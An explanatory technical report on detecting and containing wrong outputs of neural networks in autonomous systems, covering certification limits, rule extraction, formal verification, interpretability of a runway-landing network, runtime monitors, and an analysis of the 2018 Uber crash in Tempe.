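# Detecting and containing wrong outputs of learned components in autonomous systems

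## What a learned component is and why it cannot be reviewed like ordinary software

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out its task without a person at the controls. Some have existed for a long time, such as the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway. These trains have a good safety record and run in a setting that engineers control, where barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with self-driving cars and factory robots that work beside people, both of which operate in far less orderly surroundings.

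Newer autonomous systems have to find pedestrians, lane markings or a runway in raw sensor data. Nobody has written rules that do this well enough, so engineers use a training program to derive the behaviour from examples. The result is a learned component, usually a neural network. It is right most of the time but sometimes wrong, occasionally in ways no engineer foresaw. Its users therefore need a way to detect wrong outputs while the system is running and keep them from doing harm.

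### Training and weights

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and multiplies them by other numbers, called weights. It then adds up the products and passes the sums through simple fixed functions. It repeats these steps layer after layer until a few output numbers remain. Programmers choose the shape of the formula but not the weights.

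Training does that. The training program feeds in an example with a known right answer and measures how far the output lies from that answer, using a score called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, which way the loss would fall if the weight changed a little, and moves the weight a small step that way:

w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The program goes through the whole set of examples like this, usually many times over. At the end there are often millions of individually adjusted weights, or even billions, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note. The hope is that a network that works on the training examples will also work on similar ones. No strong method exists to guarantee it.

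In one kind of landing system, a camera photographs the runway on approach and a neural network marks the runway's corners in the picture. Because the real corners have known coordinates, ordinary geometry can then calculate the aircraft's position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus research system of this kind, in which a fusion step combines the position estimate with other measurements. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a corner that is more than two pixels off can shift the position estimate by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight.

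The network that Valentin and colleagues built is simple enough at its output end to follow by hand. It cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. For each of the four corners it multiplies that list by 384 weights and adds up the products, which gives every patch a score. It converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and the predicted corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by those shares:

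corner = Σ α_p · c_p, with α_p = exp(w·z_p) / Σ_q exp(w·z_q)

Here z_p is the list of numbers for patch p, w is the list of weights for the corner in question, and c_p is the centre of the patch. This last step has 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights, and the part of the network before it has far more. An engineer can print out every weight, but the printout is a column of decimals with no rule such as "if two white edges meet at the near end, then mark a corner". The network's response to white edges depends on all the weights together.

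Designers choose the loss, but it shapes the component's behaviour only indirectly. YOLO-Pose, the family of networks that Klushyn and colleagues build on, trains on a similarity score for each point, exp(−d² / 2s²κ²), where d is the distance between the predicted and the true point, s² the area of the object and κ an allowance for imprecise labels. Training pushes this score towards one. But the curve is nearly flat at large distances, so a very large miss and one half as large both score about zero, and training gains almost nothing by reducing the first to the second. The formula therefore tolerates occasional very large misses, although no one specified that behaviour. Klushyn and colleagues list this flatness among the reasons why large errors can be more common than a bell curve would predict.

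### The ordinary route to safe software, and where it breaks

Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in general form, the established procedure for engineering software that could kill someone. Analysts first identify hazards, meaning circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm, by asking what would happen if a given output of the planned system were late, wrong or missing. From the hazards they derive requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, such as keeping the estimated position of an aircraft within a certain number of metres of its true position. A specification then defines how each component must behave to meet those requirements, and programmers write code to the specification.

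Reviewers must verify that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that any code the requirements do not cover, such as unused functions in a mathematics library, is harmless. Tests help but are not sufficient, because aviation requires failure rates too low to demonstrate with any feasible amount of testing.

Engineers often draw the procedure as a V. One side goes down from system requirements to more detailed ones, and the other goes up through checking and assembling the parts. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that the V does not work for machine learning because machine learning is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The word "probabilistic" can mislead, because although the evidence that an output is right is statistical, a network with fixed weights will ordinarily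 give the same output for the same picture. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer insist that the outputs of such systems are neither random nor unpredictable.

The ordinary review process fails at the specification. Hazard analysis still works for the runway camera, and so does a requirement such as "mark each corner to within two pixels". But a specification would also have to define a runway corner in terms of the image's 50,176 pixels, including at dusk, in haze and on worn paint. If anyone could write that definition, there would be little need for a network. Instead, the designers use a set of labelled pictures, which leaves their intent implicit.

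In ordinary avionics, a reviewer can trace source code back to the requirement it serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, notes that a machine produced the low-level design of a learned component, and no one can trace it directly to functional needs. Test coverage is also uninformative. For a conventional program, reviewers measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, because an untouched branch points to a missing test or to code that nobody asked for. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test case can score 100%. Reviewers also cannot assess whether the unrequested parts of a network are harmless, since no one can say which weights those would be.

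Ordinary code review is still useful. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, ran a commercial bug-finding tool over the source code of YOLO, a widely used network for recognising objects. The tool found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero in the training code, and unchecked memory operations that could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights. These faults should all be fixed, but fixing them does not establish whether YOLO, working exactly as programmed, will recognise a cyclist. Khlaaf and Ryan write that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Researchers have tried to examine directly what a network has learned, by extracting rules from its trained weights or proving properties of them, but have so far succeeded only on narrow questions.

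Regulators accept this diagnosis. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) concedes that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and holds that no one can separate a model's behaviour from the data and process that produced it. To address this, the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard adds a second V for data and training, which turns the V into a W. Its first issue goes only as far as level C on aviation's criticality scale, where level A is for functions whose failure could bring down the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement on what to require at levels A and B, which would presumably include a camera that an airliner relied on to land. They also describe a learned component that was approved under existing American rules, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes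 to a pilot, who remains free to ignore it. It is at level D and replaces a slower conventional algorithm that it could be compared with, whereas perception has no such reference.

### Perception, action and the world model

An autonomous system has two parts, perception and action. The perception part uses sensor data to maintain a world model, which is the system's current picture of its surroundings. The action part uses that model to choose and carry out the next move. McDermid and colleagues divide the same cycle into four steps (sense, understand, decide, act). They illustrate the first two with a barometer that senses air pressure and a calculation that derives altitude from the pressure.

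In a self-driving car, the world model holds the road layout, the signs and signals, and the position and likely intentions of every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the local model and distinguish it from the domain model, which covers how such things move, including braking distances, tyre friction and human reaction times. Designers can write a domain model by hand or train one, but the local model has to be built from sensor data, and for cameras this generally requires learned components. The runway system is mostly perception. Its world model is little more than the aircraft's own position, though *LARD 2.0* (2026) mentions projects that later connected the camera to guidance and control in simulation.

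McDermid and colleagues analyse the world model and the planning separately, because either can fail while the other works. A car may plan correctly from a world model that is missing a pedestrian, or it may have an accurate world model and still pull out in front of a lorry.

### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", words that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. Their usage goes back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before anything activates it.

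In a learned component, the fault might be a gap in the training data, such as a lack of pictures of people pushing bicycles across a road at night. The fault stays dormant until such a person appears. The world model then contains an error, and if the car drives on, a failure follows. The right term also depends on which system it describes. A wrong output is a failure of the network, but it is so far only an error in the car as a whole, and there may be time to deal with it.

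In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount from the accident report that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser scanner then labelled her "other", then a vehicle, then alternated between the two, before labelling her a bicycle at 2.6 seconds, "unknown" at 1.5 and a bicycle again at 1.2. The car combined its sensor readings using a crude priority scheme, and the changing labels kept its tracking software from establishing a path for her. The error was in the car's world model for more than five seconds before it became a failure, which left time to catch it.

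Bloomfield and Rushby arrange all this in a model with four states.

| State | Self-driving car | Runway camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The world model matches the road | The position estimate is within tolerance |
| In error | A pedestrian is missing from the world model | A corner is several pixels off, and so the position is wrong |
| Failed safely | The car gives up the trip and stops out of traffic | The crew breaks off the approach |
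| Failed unsafely | The car hits the pedestrian | The aircraft comes down short of the runway |

Each of the classic safety strategies addresses a different transition between these states. Fault avoidance is meant to keep the system from leaving the working state for the error state. Fault tolerance allows for errors and brings the system back to the working state before they do damage. Failure management and resilience apply when fault tolerance has not succeeded. They either steer the system towards a safe failure, as when a defective train stops and the operator withdraws it from service, or repair and adapt the system after an unsafe one, as when a crash leads to new signalling rules.

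### Why the weight falls on monitors and fallbacks

Conventional safety engineering relies on avoiding faults. Reviewers who understand a design almost completely can justify the belief that it contains few faults or none, and fault tolerance mainly covers hardware that wears out. Reviewers cannot understand a learned component that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for it. Others try to earn trust in the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis, and Bloomfield and Rushby grant that most real systems will need some combination of fault avoidance and fault tolerance. But even Valentin and colleagues, who work on interpreting the runway network, concede that no one can yet fully explain how a deep network reaches its outputs.

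That leaves tolerance and the management of failure, both of which need a monitor and a fallback. A monitor, which some authors call a guard, checks another component during operation and raises an alarm when its output looks unsafe to use. The fallback is what the system does instead of using that output. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a British professional network, gives sanity checks on a car's computed route as an example of a monitor. For the runway camera, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to detect and reject faulty network outputs. The aircraft tolerates the fault if it then drops the camera's measurement and flies on with its other instruments, but fails safely if it has nothing else to rely on and the crew breaks off the approach.

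A monitor can only catch what someone has defined as wrong, and networks are trained for tasks where nobody could define what is right. Monitoring is still possible because a safety requirement is often much simpler than the task. An engineer can write a check that the planned path stays clear of every pedestrian in the world model, even though no one can specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. This works best where the monitor's inputs don't depend on a learned component. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a drone is confined to a block of airspace, and conventional navigation equipment can detect whether it has strayed and conventional guidance can bring it back. A self-driving car has no equally simple way to locate pedestrians. Its world model comes from learned perception, so a planned path can pass every check against that model and still lead the car into a person who is missing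 from it.

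## How far a learned function can be turned back into rules

Monitors and fallbacks would matter less if engineers could extract from a trained network the rules that nobody managed to write beforehand. A reviewer would need analysable rules, which state what the component does in a form that a person or a tool can check against the requirements for every input the rules cover. Researchers have tried to obtain such rules by imitating the network with a simpler program, proving individual properties of it, interpreting the numbers inside it and, for language models, reading the reasoning the model writes out.

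### Imitating the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs, such as whether another aircraft is less than 500 metres away. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from the first question to a leaf is a rule that a reviewer can check.

Engineers extract a decision tree from a network by running the network on many inputs and training the tree on its outputs instead of the true answers. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm worked this way in the 1990s. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) recounts that TREPAN also had the network label artificial examples when there were too few real ones. Controllers need an extra step, because a tree that steers slightly differently from the network soon reaches situations the network never reached. The method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations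 with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore trains the tree on situations that either of them reaches.

The usual score is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree T and the network N agree:

fidelity = (number of test inputs x with T(x) = N(x)) / (number of test inputs)

Fidelity measures how closely a tree matches the network, whether or not the network is correct. A tree with perfect fidelity therefore repeats all the network's mistakes. If a tree outperforms the network, it is a poor description of it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), one tree did much better at a simulated moon landing than the network it was supposed to imitate.

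High average fidelity can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If a network is wrong on one input in 100 and a tree agrees with it on 99% of inputs, the tree may match every correct output and reproduce none of the errors. *NN2Rules* (2022) adds a useful measure for this, the fidelity on only the inputs that the network gets wrong.

Readability is harder to measure, but the number of rules is a reasonable proxy, and it tends to grow quickly. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree with 100 leaves from a network that reconfigures a power grid. An engineer could read the tree in an afternoon, but it matched the network's first choice in only 78.3% of test states (its fidelity). Larger models were not always more faithful, and a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total reached only 63.3%. In *Formal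 Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each controller has 50 inputs, and its tree contains about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A reviewer can count which questions recur (18% concern the distance to the nearest target) but is unlikely to absorb them all as a set of rules. *ReShap* (2026) prints its trees cut down to three levels but reports the fidelity of the full trees.

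Some neural networks can be converted into rules with perfect fidelity. In many networks, each neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. Once the pattern of on and off is fixed, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, use this to build a tree that tests the neurons in turn and reproduces the network exactly. But each test involves a weighted sum of many inputs, and each extra neuron can double the number of patterns. A network with 300 neurons allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90, although only some can occur. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, and that image networks may still be too large for the method.

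How readable the extracted rules are depends largely on what the inputs mean. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), a decision tree was given the ratio b²/ac and had to classify whether a quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has real or complex solutions. It learned the textbook boundary at 4 and classified every case correctly. The moon-landing trees in *ReShap* are also easy to read because they split on position, speed, angle and leg contact. For video games played from the screen, the same method has to split on 16 features that a neural network computes from the picture, so the opaque part has only moved to an earlier stage.

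The runway camera from the previous section has the same problem. A tree of depth 15 tests at most 15 of the image's 50,176 pixels on any path, and a test such as "is pixel 20,311 brighter than 0.4?" does not describe any feature of a runway. A tree that could use the runway's edge as an input would be much better, but finding that edge is what the network was trained to do.

### Proving a property for every input in a region

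Formal verification checks one property of a network without describing the whole network. An engineer specifies the property as a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet throughout that region. A program called a solver then either finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region that breaks the condition, or proves that none exists. A proof covers every input in the region, including the infinitely many that are never tested.

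A network with two neurons is enough to show how such a proof can work:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the output must stay below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1 over that range, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. The solver then cuts the range at zero. The first term is zero for negative x and the second is zero for positive x, so the output is at most 1 in each half, which is below the limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools of both 2025 and 2026 combined bounding and cutting in this way, with tighter bounds and on graphics processors. However, a large network may need an enormous number of cuts.

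The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers computed scores for these advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table of over two gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older avionics. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in about three megabytes. Each network covers one previous advisory and one range of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The networks take five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft.

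Because the inputs are physical quantities and the table is a reference, researchers could write down ten properties that the networks ought to have. One such property might rule out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The first attempts to check these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the tools had 116 seconds to check each combination of network and property, and three tools settled all 186 combinations. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

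Even a full set of proofs would cover only single advisories, whereas a collision results from a sequence of them. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed sequences in which each advisory changes the geometry for the next. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, and still found the system unsafe.

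Larger networks are not always harder to verify, as a selection of the winning tool's results from the 2026 competition shows.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
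| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of proving something about a network depends as much on the region of inputs and the kind of arithmetic as on the number of weights. For VGG16, the questions concern small changes to chosen pixels of particular pictures. A vision transformer, the type of network in the runway study, uses more complicated functions that are harder to bound. The two transformers in the competition were deliberately tiny and recognised only about 60% of ordinary pictures, and the questions about them allowed each colour value to change by just 1/255.

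Another tool, ACT, scored 200 out of 200 on the transformers, but the benchmark's designers had removed the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. ACT also returned ten faulty results on other benchmarks. The overall winner had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, counting answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also reason as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers, so a property that barely holds in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

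A more basic problem with image networks is that there is little to prove about them. The usual property is local robustness, which means the answer stays the same when a given picture changes slightly. Khlaaf and Ryan object that the size of the permitted change is arbitrary, and that no one can list all the pictures around which the answer should be stable. A proof about one photograph of a runway does not cover another taken the next day. One workaround is to attach a second network that generates the picture. In a benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera, this reduces the solver's inputs to four, two for the aircraft's position and angle and two for the appearance of the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, but the answers apply only to pictures that the second network can generate.

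For language models, the regions themselves are a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 texts of ten pieces, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Researchers have had to settle for partial results. For example, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the behaviour of GPT-2's first two layers, one at a time, around five sample inputs.

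*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that derives a rule from an ACAS Xu network and uses a solver to prove that whenever the rule's conditions hold, the advisory is "clear of conflict". But the conditions are about the values of neurons in the third layer, and someone still has to work out what those neurons represent.

### Reading the internals of a landing network

Valentin and colleagues tried to do this for their runway network, which turns each patch of the picture into a list of 384 numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. They assumed instead that a recognisable feature, such as a painted edge, appears as a fixed pattern across all 384, and that any one patch contains only a few such patterns. An algorithm called K-SVD searched for 512 patterns, which they call atoms, from which it could approximately rebuild every list:

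z_p ≈ x_1·d_1 + x_2·d_2 + … + x_512·d_512, with at most eight of the x's different from zero

Here z_p is the list for patch p, each d is an atom, and each x measures how strongly that atom is present. The rebuilt lists retained more than 90% of the variation in the originals.

Valentin and colleagues next separated atoms that respond to the runway, which they call content, from those that respond to the look of the imagery, which they call style. Their images come from two simulators and two satellite image services. A runway edge should appear about equally often in all four sources, but the colour palette of any one source should not. For each atom, they measured how often it was active in each source and divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. They classed the half of the atoms with the lower ratios as content and the rest as style.

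This rule would label half the atoms of any network as content, so the labels need other support. When Valentin and colleagues looked at the patches that most strongly activated a slightly curated set of atoms, the content atoms picked out threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines. They also estimated that content atoms account for 82% of the network's reliance when it places the corners. But a second version of the network, trained from scratch, scored 80% on the same measure with a median error of 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9, so the measure does not capture what made the first version more accurate.

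The monitor built on these atoms averages the lists of all the patches, giving most weight to the patches that the network used to place the corners, and records which atoms are present in the average. Each atom present adds a fixed amount to a score, and the monitor rejects a picture if its score is too low. Training favoured a small number of atoms and kept 34, of which 78% were content. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one, was 0.96 (guessing would give 0.5).

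Valentin and colleagues made the bad pictures by cropping the same images as the good ones so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. Their result is good evidence that the network's internal numbers can be used to tell whether the runway is in view. They did not test whether the monitor detects a ten-pixel error in a corner's position when the runway is clearly visible, which is the more dangerous error for a landing aircraft. Large errors do occur, since the mean error on the test pictures was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median. Valentin and colleagues call a picture "out-of-model-scope" when the internal features that the network relies on are missing, although elsewhere the term covers any input on which a component gives an unacceptable output.

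They also acknowledge that an atom that responds to clear skies would be mistaken for content if all four sources happened to show clear skies. They have not yet switched atoms off one by one to find out which ones cause the output.

The stability of such features is also uncertain. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested related methods on language models by replacing a single word with a synonym and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. In one analysis of GPT-2, the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) averaged 0.37 across the layers, which means about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same. Another analysis of GPT-2 averaged 0.79, and the averages for the other models fell in between. Part of the instability comes from the models themselves, because GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after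 21% of these substitutions. Until someone runs the equivalent test on the runway atoms, an engineer should be cautious about treating them as a fixed vocabulary.

### The written reasoning of language models

Some robots and vehicles now plan with language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than 512 atoms, but it is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. It is another output of the same weights, and a model can reach an answer by steps that it never writes down, or write plausible steps that had no influence on the answer. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn against confusing reasoning that such a model supports with reasoning that carries a formal guarantee. The text may still help an investigator find a mistake.

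### Which tasks can be reduced to rules

The behaviour of ACAS Xu can be expressed in analysable rules. The system has few inputs, all with a physical meaning, and a table already gives the intended answers. The network is used to save memory, and *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes a way to compress the table without a network. The Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes is similar, since it replaced a conventional algorithm.

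Engineers can turn part of a learned function back into rules when the inputs are measurable but numerous, or when they can specify some aspects of the right answer. The networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts take hundreds of sensor readings, and no short set of rules would reproduce them. But engineers can require the prediction to move in the right direction when the readings shift, and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 questions about such requirements. The requirements are analysable rules, but they leave most of the network's behaviour undescribed.

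The premise holds for cameras and open-ended language. Khlaaf and Ryan's main objection was that perception has no mathematical specification to verify against. Solvers have become far more powerful since they wrote their guidance, but faster solvers do not supply that specification. An engineer may be able to prove that a runway network gives the same answer when a given picture is made slightly brighter, but not that the answer is right.

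## What counts as a wrong output

Judging an output wrong requires a reference to compare it with. Learned perception has no specification, so developers use the correct answers recorded in labelled test images. Images from a real approach to a runway have no labels, and an aircraft with another reliable source for the positions of the runway's corners would have little use for the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking learned components during operation but concede that this is not always possible for perception, "where we have no independent knowledge of the world".

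When the true answer is unavailable, engineers often use a proxy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes how operators track drift, a change in the statistics of the inputs or outputs since training. Drift can be a sign of trouble, but a network may be right about an unusual picture and wrong about an ordinary one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines the set of inputs on which a given network is correct, but calls the definition purely theoretical because finding the boundary of that set would require the true answer for every possible input. A monitor can therefore only estimate whether an output is wrong. Engineers measure how good its estimates are on recorded or simulated data, and the result depends on how they define "wrong".

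### Inaccurate outputs, hazardous errors and violations

An output is inaccurate if it differs from the truth by more than a stated tolerance. An error is hazardous if it could contribute to harm in the current situation. An action is a violation if it breaks a stated requirement, such as keeping one metre away from pedestrians.

The tolerance is a choice. Dario and colleagues trained a network to draw a box around the runway in a picture, and scored each box by its overlap with the true one:

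IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one of them covers)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box has the right size but is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the shared area is 0.75 of a box and the total area is 1.25, so the IoU is 0.6. This box counts as correct under the usual threshold of 0.5 but wrong under the stricter 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for landing. With their threshold, the network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test pictures.

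Each kind of wrongness can occur without the other two. If a car's software misses a pedestrian who stays on the far pavement, the world model is inaccurate, but the car drives as it would have anyway. If the software places a 12-metre lorry one metre too far ahead, the IoU in a top-down view is 11/13, or 0.85, so the output counts as accurate. The error is still hazardous, because a car that plans to stop one metre behind the lorry will touch it. If the lorry pulls away in time, the car breaks no requirement. A car with a perfectly accurate world model can also break a requirement, for example by crossing a solid line on an empty road to get around a fallen branch.

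The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that overestimating the distance to a truck is more dangerous than underestimating it, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) builds this into a score by rejecting detections that place an object's nearest surface too far away. Ordinary accuracy scores ignore the difference, so, according to *EPSM* (2025), a detector can score well on them and still make mistakes that could cause severe accidents.

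Engineers can also judge an error by how it affects the driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) feeds a planner first the true objects and then the detected ones, and measures the difference between the two predictions of the car's future positions. Missing a pedestrian who does not affect the route therefore adds almost nothing to the measured difference. But the method needs the true objects, so engineers can use it only after the event. Also, a large change of path is not always dangerous.

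### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash of March 2018 shows why these meanings need to be kept apart. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. At 9:58 p.m. a modified Volvo was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 mph, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place without a crossing. The car's recorded data give this sequence:

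| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, the laser scanner, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
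| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The label "pedestrian" would not have fully solved the problem, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could infer a goal for them only from their speed and direction, and only while the label stayed the same.

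At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the system was allowed to apply. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases, during which the software checked the hazard and the employee could take over, but no alert sounded. When the pause ended, the car could not avoid her within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her 0.2 seconds later at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

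The pause probably made the crash worse. The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a cap on how quickly the braking could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, applying 7 m/s² at once, without that cap, would have slowed the car to about 18 mph by the time it reached her.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could recognise pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's walk with the factory brake active. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results assume ideal sensors, but a British test centre that restaged the crash with a dummy also found that the brake either prevented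 the impact or greatly reduced its speed.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond in time. It named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

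### Which error mattered

The sensors detected an object from 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the measured positions were accurate enough for investigators to reconstruct where the woman had walked. All the labels were inaccurate, although "bicycle" came close. But a car should brake for a cyclist crossing its lane as it would for a pedestrian, so a wrong label need not have been hazardous. The hazardous error was the system's prediction, until 1.5 seconds before the impact, that she would stay out of the car's lane. The labels contributed to this error by triggering a rule that discarded her earlier positions.

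Bloomfield and Rushby give a slightly different account, blaming the way the car combined its sensor data. That explains the first change of label, when the source switched from radar to lidar, but all the later labels came from lidar alone. After the crash, Uber changed the rule so that the software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In the company's simulation, newer software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and stopped in time. However, that version also recognised pedestrians better and allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings, so we cannot tell from the simulation how much the new rule alone would have helped.

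It is harder to say when the car's first violation occurred. The car reported no sensor or system failure. A monitor that compared the software with its specification would have rejected nothing, because the discarded positions, the pause and the gentle slowdown were all part of the design. Even a check that the car's route stayed one metre clear of every predicted path would probably have passed until 1.5 seconds before the impact. The changing labels were a better warning, because the same object cannot be both a vehicle and a bicycle. A monitor could have established from them that some labels were wrong without knowing which.

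### Missed errors, false alarms and AUROC

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second pause because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Every monitor faces the same trade-off. It can miss an error by accepting a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. Engineers usually express its performance as two rates:

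detection rate = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

false-alarm rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Most monitors give each output a suspicion score and reject it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, ranges from 0 to 1. As with the runway monitor in the previous section, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half.

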